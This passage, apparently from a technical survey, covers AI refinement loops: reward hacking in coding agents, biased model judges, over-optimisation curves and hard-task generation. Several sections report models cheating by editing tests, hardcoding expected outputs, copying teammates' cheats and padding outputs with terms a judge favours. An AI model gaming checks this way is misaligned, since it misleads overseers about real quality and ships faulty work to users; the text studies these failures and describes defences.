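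The danger could be greater when agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

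In Vaid's study, 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Any loop that keeps a shared record or a population of programs could have the same problem, because later rounds can copy what earlier ones tried. The study looked at exposure to other agents' cheats, so it doesn't show how a single model responds to its own rejected cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the history is an easy precaution in either case.

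### When a test rejects correct work

ImpossibleBench creates faulty tests on purpose, but faulty tests also occur in ordinary loops. If one of the shipping tests mistakenly expects $8 for a 4 kg parcel, a correct program will get a false fail in every round until the budget runs out. The model can pass only by changing the test or by adding a line such as `if kg == 4: return 8`. Adding that line raises the score but makes a working program overcharge the shop's customers.

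Something similar probably happened in Ahmed and Shinnar's experiment. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system that wrote their visible tests reportedly produces a correct test (one that fails on the old code and passes on the developers' own fix) for only 63% of issues. Many of the 220 failures that started the loop may therefore have come from faulty tests. The model could change the test, but in 18 of the 22 cases where it reached a pass, it changed only the code. One of these revisions called a text-replacement function three times just to satisfy the test. Other fixes accessed private parts of the program, which creates a security risk.

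When a test is wrong, a model needs a way to end the loop without cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave models the option to stop and flag a task for a human. On the contradictory software issues, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The researchers had already instructed the models to stop and explain any faulty test, but the loop had kept returning failures and prompting another attempt. With the new option, the models could submit a specific phrase that ended the run immediately.

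The "impossible" verdict in Claude Code's goal command serves the same purpose, but it works only if the model, or whatever checks its progress, uses it. Being able to flag a task made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Read-only tests worked better for that model because it cheated mainly by editing the tests.

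## When the grader is another language model

Essays, business plans and design proposals have no tests that a computer can run, so a loop that refines them usually relies on a language model, called the judge, to score each draft against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and suggest improvements. The judge is often the same model as the writer, with different instructions.

A test suite usually misses a fault because no test happens to touch it, so its errors are mostly isolated. A judge's errors tend to be systematic and affect every draft with the same feature. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples from months of running such loops on contracts and code. One program never released the memory it used and would eventually have crashed. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and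 the judge praised this as defensive programming. Averaging ten scores from the same judge would reduce the random error but not the leniency.

A loop can learn to exploit a grader's preferences. In one of Wahi's loops, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that checked contracts, and a judge decided whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain terms, so the new instructions told the agent to begin every explanation with a set passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying problems.

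Held-out cases don't protect against this, because wording that raises the judge's scores on old contracts will also raise them on new ones. In Wahi's largest set, of 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for revision and by 10.5 on the held-out ones. The agent therefore probably hadn't memorised answers. But a model judge scored both groups, and an independent check needs a different grader as well as different cases.

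When the same model writes and grades the output, it may make the same errors in both roles. It will then tend to produce the faults that it overlooks when grading.

### Five rounds of essay editing

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a judge's scores can rise while human scores don't. They started with 23 personal essays written by people for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the same model, acting as author, revised it. Each essay went through five revisions, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

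The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities and gave them the same rubric. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. A second copy of the judge also scored each version without seeing the earlier drafts or influencing the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell on the last version. The two clearly agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one revision or eventually fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising again by the later versions.

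The scores from the second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge stayed close to the human raters' scores. The model could judge the essays reasonably well, so something about its position in the loop must have distorted its scores. To find out what, the researchers varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three previous rounds.

With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A bias toward later drafts can't fully explain this, because a judge that saw three rounds while the author saw one was also shown that it was scoring a revision. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they didn't test this directly. With 23 essays, a real gap could also easily fail to reach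 significance.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models with human ratings of every round. The closest evidence from human raters comes from *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), in which people rated documents over ten rounds of revision by models from 2024. GPT-4o edited cautiously, and its documents improved steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more correct edits, but its long insertions changed the meaning and lowered its ratings. Ten rounds can produce real gains in writing, depending on how the model edits.

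*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge-guided loop on patent applications. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted applications for nine inventions and revised them over four rounds. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 when the model received the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it was only asked to improve the draft. Revising without the judge's report therefore produced about 70% of the gain.

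A patent attorney also scored 22 drafts on the same criteria. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the judge and the attorney ranked the drafts in the same order.

| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of figures | 0.83 | +2.6 |
| Strength of disclosure | 0.62 | +3.4 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.6 |
| Strength of claims | 0.10 | +0.1 |
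| Resilience in examination | 0.04 | +1.6 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.9 |

Each of the judge's scores was an average of five separate evaluations, so most of the excess is bias rather than noise. Agreement was weakest on the claims, which define what a patent protects, and on how well the application would survive examination by the patent office, although the overall correlation looks reassuring. With only 22 drafts, the true correlation for claims could be as high as 0.5. Even so, a loop could raise the overall score by improving the figures without improving the legal substance. Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a higher score from the judge doesn't show that an attorney would prefer the draft.

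Superficial edits can also raise a judge's score. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had the model Qwen3.6-35B review 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences, then edit them for ten rounds in response to its own reviews. As a control, the model reviewed the unedited papers again.

| Type of editing | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
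| Anything that might help, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

More than half of the unedited papers received a different score the second time, so only about nine points of the 36% can be attributed to the cosmetic edits. Letting the model invent results didn't help more, perhaps because it seldom did so and mostly added detail about methods. No human reviewers read the edited papers, so some of the cosmetic edits may have made them clearer.

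### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true quality of a model's output changes as it is selected more strongly for a judge's approval. Their judges were reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, which served as the fallible judges. A language model wrote n answers to each prompt, a small judge selected the answer it scored highest, and the large model scored that answer.

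The formula starts with a distance d, which measures how far the chosen answers differ, as a group, from the model's ordinary ones:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. (The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With one answer there is no selection, so d is 0. The average true quality of the chosen answer, counting an ordinary answer as 0, then follows

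R = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the judge. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the judge's score keeps rising. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
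|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Sixteen answers bring 90% of the possible gain, and going from 147 to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The fall in quality after the peak distinguishes this problem from overfitting by selection, in which luck inflates the top answer's score but doesn't make that answer a bad choice. Quality can fall only if the judge increasingly favours worse answers.

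The curve doesn't apply to every judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes other possible shapes, in which true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. For example, if a judge overrates every draft by two points, the draft it scores highest is still the best one, so choosing from more drafts does no harm.

Quality can also stay flat. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write programs and judge its own work. When the model chose the program it judged best out of 16 instead of taking the first, the share it approved rose from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

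A refinement loop is even less likely to follow the curve, because the formula for d assumes n independent answers from an unchanged model. Selection can only return an answer the model might have written anyway. A revision responds to the judge's comments, so it can move much further in one round, towards better writing or, if the comments are unsound, towards the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues found that even selection and reinforcement learning produced curves of different forms, and they warn against using d to compare methods. A developer therefore can't use the formula to work out a safe number of rounds.

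### When the text stops changing

A loop without a reliable judge could stop when the model has no more changes to make. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times in a row while preserving every claim and number. Each time, the model saw only the paper's title and the current version of the abstract.

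The edits shrank quickly. With the model always choosing its most likely output, the first revision changed about 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point where the model returned it unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the normal setting, which allows some randomness, the average size of edit t closely followed

0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

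The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. The second is a floor of 0.7%, for the small changes in punctuation and phrasing that never stop.

A model can stop changing an abstract because the abstract is good or because the model fails to detect its faults. The evidence that these abstracts improved is weak. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and chose the final one every time. The average conciseness score it gave rose by 0.3 points after the first revision and by another 0.8 over the next nine, although those nine changed very little. The small edits may have made a large difference, but Gemini may also favor the kind of text GPT-5.5 produces after repeated revision.

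Revision doesn't always reach a stable version, either. In *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT, 2026), Claude Haiku 3.5 revised short business documents 15 times. Under one set of instructions, a 205-word document shrank to 78 words, and under another, a 345-word pitch shrank to 102. The abstracts probably stayed intact partly because the instructions protected their content.

### Letting the old version win

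*Autoreason* tries to prevent such damage by making each revision compete with the version it would replace. Each round has four steps:

1. A critic lists problems in the current version without suggesting fixes.
2. An author writes a revision that addresses them.
3. A third agent merges the current version and the revision.
4. Three judges rank all three versions without knowing which is which. First place earns three points, second place two and third place one, and the current version wins ties.

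Every agent starts without any history of the run. The loop stops when the current version has won twice in a row. Stopping after a single win would have been too early in 94% of the runs examined, and requiring three wins left 24% of them unable to stop.

With Claude Sonnet 4, the method ranked first on three of five writing tasks, ahead of four simpler kinds of revision. In one run that continued past its stopping point, six of seven judges preferred the round 15 version to the round 25 version. The method seems mainly to keep further revision from making the text worse. On one task, it scored 15 out of 21 with about 90 requests to the model, while ordinary critique and revision scored 16 after 15 rounds but only 11 after 90.

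The results for the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, depended heavily on the task. The table shows scores out of 35 from a panel of seven judges.

| Method | Design for a notification system, no length limit | Startup pitch, 500 words from fixed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revise | 31 | 10 |
| "Improve this document" | 30 | 27 |
| Harsh critic | 23 | 13 |
| Minimal changes | 14 | 25 |
| *Autoreason* | 7 | 30 |

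On the open-ended design, the loop ran for 50 rounds without stopping, because the current version won only six of them, while the merged version won more than 30. Each choice looked like an improvement, yet the final document came last. When the researchers required a new version to win by at least two points, the loop stopped after 15 rounds, but its output still ranked near the bottom. Comparing versions in pairs or threes therefore doesn't guarantee progress over a long run. The limited task left less room to drift, although the winning pitch was still 632 words long.

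All the writing results come from model judges, so they can't show whether people would prefer the documents. The paper also reports gains on programming problems with hidden tests, such as 77% against 73% for Sonnet 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance. But the programming version used test results in place of the judges, so it provides little evidence about whether judging by comparison works.

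### Making the judge more reliable

**A judge without the history** is easy to set up and has the strongest human evidence behind it: GPT-3.5 scored essays much as people did when it couldn't see the earlier drafts. But Pan and colleagues used that judge only to observe. If its scores had guided the revisions, the writer might have learned to satisfy it too. Hiding the order of the drafts is a similar precaution. In *MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, scores rose to a perfect 10 within four rounds, and the researchers suspected that the judge scored later drafts higher simply because they came later. A model that compared versions without knowing their order still favored the later ones, and the researchers agreed after a brief inspection. The comparison rules out an effect of knowing the order, but not a preference shared by the writer and the judge.

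**A different judge model** helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. In Zhou's programming experiment, the original judge approved 45% of the wrong programs. Also requiring approval from two larger judges, one from another model family, reduced this to 16%. If the three judges' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 7%. A stricter panel will also reject more good work.

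The overlap worsened after Zhou trained a model on school mathematics problems using its own approval as the reward. A panel of judges from three model families then accepted 55% of its wrong answers, up from 44% before training. Training pushes a model to satisfy its judge more strongly than a few rounds of revision do, and all these judges were fairly small. In *RLSR* (2025), models in training quickly learned to fool small judges, while GPT-4o resisted.

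On problems with a definite answer, Zhou found that a judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, compared with 72% when it was instructed to recompute the answer. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and the smallest judge did slightly worse with it on code. An essay has no single right answer, but a judge can commit in advance to narrow yes-or-no criteria, like those in RefineBench's checklists. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports that people agreed with a model's verdicts on single criteria at least 95% of the time, on both first drafts and revisions. That check covered only 60 verdicts, and two of the paper's authors did the rating.

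Rewriting the rubric may achieve little. Wahi spent four rounds tightening the definitions and adding rules for a judge of code quality, and its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. That is only three more matching scores on 54 programs than the original rubric produced, and a model had supplied most of the reference scores, but the change takes almost no effort.

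**Occasional human checks** can reveal errors that all the models share. In another of Wahi's loops, a model meant to improve a judge's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the scoring script recorded a default rating of 3 every time. Because that default was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, the loop selected the placeholder as its best rubric. A person noticed the mistake while reviewing the results.

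A simple check is to show people the first and last drafts of several documents, in random order, and ask which they prefer. If revision made no difference, they would choose the last draft in at least nine of ten pairs only about 1% of the time. Ten pairs are enough to confirm a large improvement but not a moderate one. If people preferred the last draft 70% of the time, it would win nine or more pairs in only about 15% of checks. Each pair also needs several raters, because people disagree. In the data that Hatzel and colleagues used, the correlation between human reviews of the same paper was only 0.26. The raters' verdicts should not be fed back into the loop, just as the results of any held-out test should not be.

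## Loops that must produce something difficult

Some loops have to produce a problem instead of a solution. An examiner may want a question that current models can't answer, or a lab may want training tasks slightly beyond its model's ability. To pass the loop's test, a task must be valid, meaning that it has a right answer, gives enough information to find that answer, and comes with a grader that accepts it. The task must also meet a difficulty criterion, usually a limit on how often a chosen solver, typically a language model, succeeds. For example, the criterion might be that the solver fails at least nine times out of ten.

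A solver can fail a task because the task is hard for almost anyone, that solver has a particular weakness, the answer key is wrong, or the question leaves out a necessary fact. The score is zero in every case, so the cause can't be read from the score. A task that is hard for one model also tends to become easier for later ones. Anthropic's hiring test, for example, was much harder for Claude Opus 4 than for its successor.

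### Why tasks that look hard are often broken

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are broken, and the solver always fails the broken ones. The solver also fails 20% of the 900 valid tasks, or 180, so 36% of the 280 tasks that look hard are broken. A stronger solver that fails only 5% of the valid tasks, or 45, raises the broken share to 69%.

In general, if a share b of all tasks is broken and the solver fails a share f of the valid ones, the broken share of the unsolved tasks is

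b / (b + (1 − b)f)

| Valid tasks the solver fails | Valid tasks that look hard | Broken tasks that look hard | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 5% | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Better solvers reduce the number of valid tasks that look hard, but not the number of broken ones. If f, the share of valid tasks that the solver fails, fell from 20% to 5%, the author would have to cut its rate of broken tasks from 10% to 2.7% to keep the broken share of hard-looking tasks at 36%.

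Requiring the solver to fail twice makes the problem worse. If its failures on valid tasks were independent, it would fail only 4% of them both times, and 74% of the remaining tasks would be broken. (Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so the real increase would be smaller.)

Revision adds to the pressure, because the author has to make the task harder each time the solver succeeds. Deleting a necessary fact makes the solver fail just as effectively as adding a step of reasoning. The author may not notice the deletion, because the solver's failure suggests that the task has become harder, as intended.

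### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known case of selecting questions by model failure is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by human experts. The team tested submissions on leading models and kept those that the models failed, subject to expert review. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, so they had a strong incentive to find questions that models got wrong.

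In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, judging by published research. It adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models couldn't answer.

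The benchmark's makers replied with their own check in a revised version of their paper. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% under a stricter rule by which one dissenting expert was apparently enough. The two sides therefore differ less than the headline figures suggest, and both found a substantial problem.

A small share of bad submissions could have caused this. If the filtering models failed 20% of the valid questions and all of the broken ones, about 8% of submissions being broken would be enough to make up 29% of the final set. The audit covered only questions that survived the filter, so it can't show how much the filter contributed. But a solver that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% on a set where 29% of the reference answers are wrong.

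Some questions are also hard for the uninteresting reason that the answerer must guess what the writer meant. A forum comment by Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, cites a question that asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The expected answer is oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists had made at most a few atoms. A chemist who answered radon would have misjudged the writer's intent, and oganesson may not even be a gas.

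Several groups have tried to repair the exam. Scale AI, one of its makers, removed questions that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically checked and revised the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now also lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

### FinEvo: repairing tasks as well as hardening them

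A loop can examine each failure before it accepts a task. In *FinEvo* (November 2026), Pan, Liu and colleagues built such a loop for financial spreadsheets. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, played every role. It first cleaned 11 real financial workbooks, replacing names and figures with fictional ones, and then made ten tasks from each. Half were modelling tasks, in which the model, acting as author, removed calculations for the solver to rebuild, and the rest were debugging tasks, in which it inserted errors for the solver to find and correct.

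Each round went as follows:

1. The author writes a request and an input workbook for the solver, with a private reference solution.
2. Fixed checks confirm that the reference passes, and that the unchanged input and deliberately wrong outputs fail.
3. A fresh copy of the model attempts the task without seeing the reference. It succeeds only if every target cell has the right value.
4. If the solver succeeds, the author reads how it did so, looks for shortcuts and writes a harder version.
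5. If the solver fails, the author reviews the attempt. It repairs the task if the task was at fault, and accepts it only if the solver was.

| Round | Versions written | Failed the fixed checks | Solved, then hardened | Unsolved, then revised | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 76 | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 97 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 42 |
| 3 | 55 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 25 |
| 4–10 | 95 | 23 | 35 | 7 | 30 |

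The loop had accepted 80 of the 110 tasks by round three and all of them by round ten. The last 30 tasks took 185 of the 357 versions, more than half. Validity was the main obstacle at first, since 76 of the 97 tasks returned in round one had failed the checks. From round four, the solver had solved most of the returned tasks.

The gain from each extra round fell more slowly than in most repair loops. The author's chance of producing an accepted version was 44% in rounds two and three and 32% in rounds four to ten, whereas the repair rate in Arimbur's experiment fell from 34% to 4%. This may be partly because the author could change the task itself, while a model repairing a program has to solve the same problem each time. More rounds also give the author more chances to write a faulty task that passes the review.

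In one debugging task, the solver corrected all five errors, which were simple mistakes such as a wrong sign. To make the task harder, the author replaced them with five errors of business logic. The solver corrected four but missed a formula that calculated this period's investment from next period's rate. Both versions had five errors, so the new one wasn't harder merely because it was longer.

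But length often did matter. The solver failed 26 of the 40 hardened versions that had more target cells than the version before, and 8 of the 23 that had the same number. Overall, it failed 37 of the 68 hardened versions that it properly attempted. Some of those failures were probably luck, since a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. The experiment had no control in which the solver retried the unchanged task.

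The fixed checks mostly caught construction errors, such as edits that didn't match the list of target cells. They couldn't detect when the solver lacked necessary information. One task asked for costs divided among several categories, but the author had removed the category labels and ratios. The reference solution still passed because it contained the right numbers. The solver got all 28 targets wrong, and the review identified the missing information. After the author restored the labels and ratios, the solver again got all 28 wrong, and the author accepted the task. The solver scored zero on both versions, so only the review could distinguish the unfair version from the fair one.

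The review sent back 20 of the 130 tasks that the solver failed. The reviewer was the same model as the solver, so it could have missed a fault for the same reason it had written one, though it did have the reference solution to compare with. Pan, Liu and colleagues don't claim that all 110 accepted tasks are sound. In eight of the final attempts, the solver left no readable result, which may reflect its handling of files more than the difficulty of the finance.

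### How little one failure proves

The solver had failed each accepted task once. When the same model later made five attempts at each of 22 accepted tasks, it succeeded in 25 of 110 attempts (22.7%), even though it had half as much time. The tasks were hard for the model on average, but many of the first failures must have been partly bad luck.

A single failure is compatible with almost any solve rate. If a solver succeeds half the time on each task, a filter that keeps tasks after one failed attempt will keep about half of them. Eight failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the solve rate is below about 31%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row. More attempts therefore measure difficulty better, but requiring all of them to fail also raises the share of broken tasks among those kept.

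GPT-6, a stronger solver than Qwen, solved six of eight randomly chosen FinEvo tasks, while Qwen solved none. Those six were evidently solvable, but the other two could be broken or just hard. With only eight tasks sampled, GPT-6's true failure rate on FinEvo could be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

Training on the tasks seems to have helped somewhat. After the researchers trained Qwen on 88 of the tasks, its successes on the other 22 rose from 25 to 32 in 110 attempts, which could easily be chance. On 297 financial tasks from SpreadsheetBench 2, an outside benchmark, successes rose from 39 to 57, which is better evidence. Thirteen of the 18 extra successes came from filling in templates, a type of task absent from the training set. The researchers attribute this to a general improvement in financial modelling, though better handling of spreadsheets would also explain it. They didn't train a second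 model on tasks without hardening, so the benefit of making the tasks difficult is unknown.

### Aiming for a solve rate between zero and one

A task that the solver always fails is also of little use for this kind of training. The solver attempts each task several times, and training reinforces whatever distinguished the successful attempts, so the solver learns nothing if they all fail. Many systems therefore reward tasks that the solver sometimes solves. This also excludes impossible tasks.

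*Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. In Absolute Zero, one model both sets and solves tasks about computer code, and is rewarded for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time. In R-Zero, a challenger model writes questions for a solver model, and both are trained from the same original model. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer.

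R-Zero's labels become less reliable as the questions get harder. Suppose the solver makes five attempts at a question with one tempting wrong answer. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 84% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common, and on a hard question that may be the wrong one. An ambiguous question with two equally natural readings would also produce about 50% agreement, which is the challenger's target.

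Running a program gives a more dependable answer. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a format from Absolute Zero in which the task author writes a function and a hint. The solver sees five input-output examples and must reproduce the function's behaviour on five hidden inputs. The answers can't be wrong because they come from the function, but the task can still be unfair if several functions fit the hint and the examples.

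They targeted one to three successes in eight attempts. A task with a true solve rate of 25% lands in that range about 79% of the time, and one with a solve rate of 50% about 36% of the time. Some broken tasks can also land in the range. If a multiple-choice question has five options and a meaningless answer key, a solver guessing at random will score one to three out of eight 78% of the time.

#### A cheap substitute for the solver

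Measuring solve rates is slow, because one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. PROPEL, the system that Wolf and colleagues built, does most of this measurement before training the author. It runs the solver on an initial collection of tasks, then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict which tasks fall in the target range. The probe's predictions replace the solver's attempts while the author learns to write better tasks. The researchers used the real solver again for the final evaluation.

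| Method (coding tasks, 3-billion-parameter solver) | Solver attempts for training | Valid tasks | Tasks in the target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained author | None | 67% | 10.1% |
| Training with the real solver | 53,664 | 91% | 14.0% |
| PROPEL | 22,592 | 91% | 20.0% |

Much of the improvement came from writing valid tasks. Among valid tasks, the share in the target range was about 15% for the untrained author, 15% after training with the real solver and 22% with PROPEL. Training with the real solver therefore improved validity but barely changed the difficulty of valid tasks.

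PROPEL's success is surprising because its probe classified tasks correctly only about 65% of the time, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. The task-writing model also overfitted to the probe. About 74% of the tasks it wrote were about sorting and ordering, up from 32% before training. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced that figure only to 69%, and the share of tasks in the target range fell to 17.3%. A loop that needs a varied exam would have to measure variety separately.

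In the software tasks, the author plants a bug in a real program. PROPEL raised the share of these tasks in the target range from 9.8% to 19.6% on programs it hadn't trained on. That result comes from a single training run.

### Measuring effort instead of failure

The solvers in these systems are language models, and some of them train alongside the author. A task that is hard one week may be easy the next, which makes progress difficult to measure. Singla and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed program as the solver and measuring how much work each task requires.

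Their tasks are mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as choosing which warehouses to open at the lowest total cost. The solver, SCIP, divides a problem into smaller ones and searches them until it has proved which solution is best. The number of subproblems, called nodes, measures the effort. The author's reward is

R = V × (0.70H + 0.15S + 0.15D)

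where S rewards keeping to the requested size and D rewards variety. V is 1 for a valid problem and 0 otherwise, so an invalid problem earns nothing however hard it looks. The hardness term is

H = 0.75 × (log N / log 5,000) + 0.25G

N is the number of nodes, and the fraction is capped at 1. A problem solved without search has N = 1 and scores zero on this part, one that needs 71 nodes scores half, and one that needs 5,000 or more scores full marks. G measures how far the solver's early estimate is from the best solution.

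An author can increase the solver's work without making the underlying problem harder, for example by making the problem bigger or stating a constraint more loosely than necessary. The size term discourages bigger problems. To discourage loose constraints, the researchers measure hardness after the solver's standard simplifications, and V excludes some known tricks.

Training raised the median number of nodes SCIP searched by a factor of 1.7 to 5 on warehouse problems and 1.9 to 4.5 on a graph problem. The trained models' problems were also harder for two other solvers not used in training, so the added difficulty didn't come only from weaknesses specific to SCIP.

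A solver's effort has a major advantage over its failure as a measure of difficulty, because a solver that finishes has shown that the problem has a solution. A task can therefore be shown to be both valid and hard. However, the method needs a solver that can finish, and a problem that makes the solver search many nodes isn't necessarily hard for a person or a language model.

#### Difficulty by design

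Task writers can also set the difficulty in advance, rather than selecting tasks by a solver's failures. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated websites and tasks for browser agents. They specified seven kinds of difficulty, such as the number of pages to visit and the amount of calculation. One task is to book a wedding venue on a Saturday when the price is low and the white roses are in bloom. The agent has to compare a colour-coded price calendar with a chart of flowering times and notice a 10% service fee mentioned on another page.

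A separate agent then followed each task's written solution in a real browser, and 934 of the 1,260 tasks passed. Across 14 model set-ups, average accuracy was 74% on the easiest level, 55% on the middle and 28% on the hardest, so the design largely worked.

There were 107 tasks that no model solved, including 15 on the easiest level. Those 15 may be broken, since most models solved most of the other easy tasks. If all 15 are broken and faults are equally common on every level, about 47 of the 107 unsolved tasks are broken. This estimate is rough, but it gives developers a reason to inspect unsolved tasks before treating them as the most difficult ones. The browser check can confirm that a solution works, but an agent that already has the solution is a poor judge of whether the instructions are clear.

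### Tasks with a proven solution

Many models can fail a task that is still solvable. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow several instructions given at different points in a conversation. For one part of the benchmark, programs check exact requirements, such as the position of a keyword. The model that generated a task had up to eight tries at the final answer, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one try satisfied every requirement.

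This filter left many difficult tasks. The best of 14 models passed 48.4%, and in one analysis of 1,168 tasks, 36% went unsolved by all of them. Nearly all of those must be solvable, because a model had already solved them, though a later update to the checking programs invalidated the recorded solutions of three tasks. Part of the difficulty is that each tested model got one attempt instead of eight.

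Agreement among solvers can therefore be misleading. The hardest requirement was to write a story of 26 sentences whose first letters run from A to Z. Twelve models failed it in all 369 attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on four of 31 such tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on two. The failures alone might have suggested a faulty checker, so one success is more informative than many failures. Adding more solvers helps most when they have different strengths.

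#### Whether the author's identity matters

COMPLEXIF also offers some evidence that difficulty depends on the model that writes the tasks. GPT-5.4 generated 1,010 of the tasks with exact requirements, and Claude Opus 4.6 generated 235. Models scored up to 12 percentage points higher on Claude's tasks, except Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 2.8 points lower. Claude's familiarity with its own style can't be the main explanation, since models from other companies also scored higher on its tasks.

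The difference may come mostly from which tasks ended up in each set, rather than from how the two models write. Both models drew requirements from the same fixed list, and a task was kept only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. If GPT-5.4 was better at meeting exact requirements, more of its hard tasks would have been kept. The two sets may also have differed in how many requirements their tasks had. On average, models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one requirement and 12.5% of those with three, so even a moderate difference in the mix could produce much of the gap. The researchers don't report a comparison that controls for this.

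Requiring a proven solution thus limits difficulty to what some available solver can manage. In the earlier example, if the developer keeps only tasks that the first solver fails and the stronger one solves, all 100 broken tasks are removed. If the stronger solver's 45 failures are all among the first solver's 180, this filter also removes the hardest quarter of the valid hard tasks. A developer who wants tasks that defeat the best model has no stronger solver to use.

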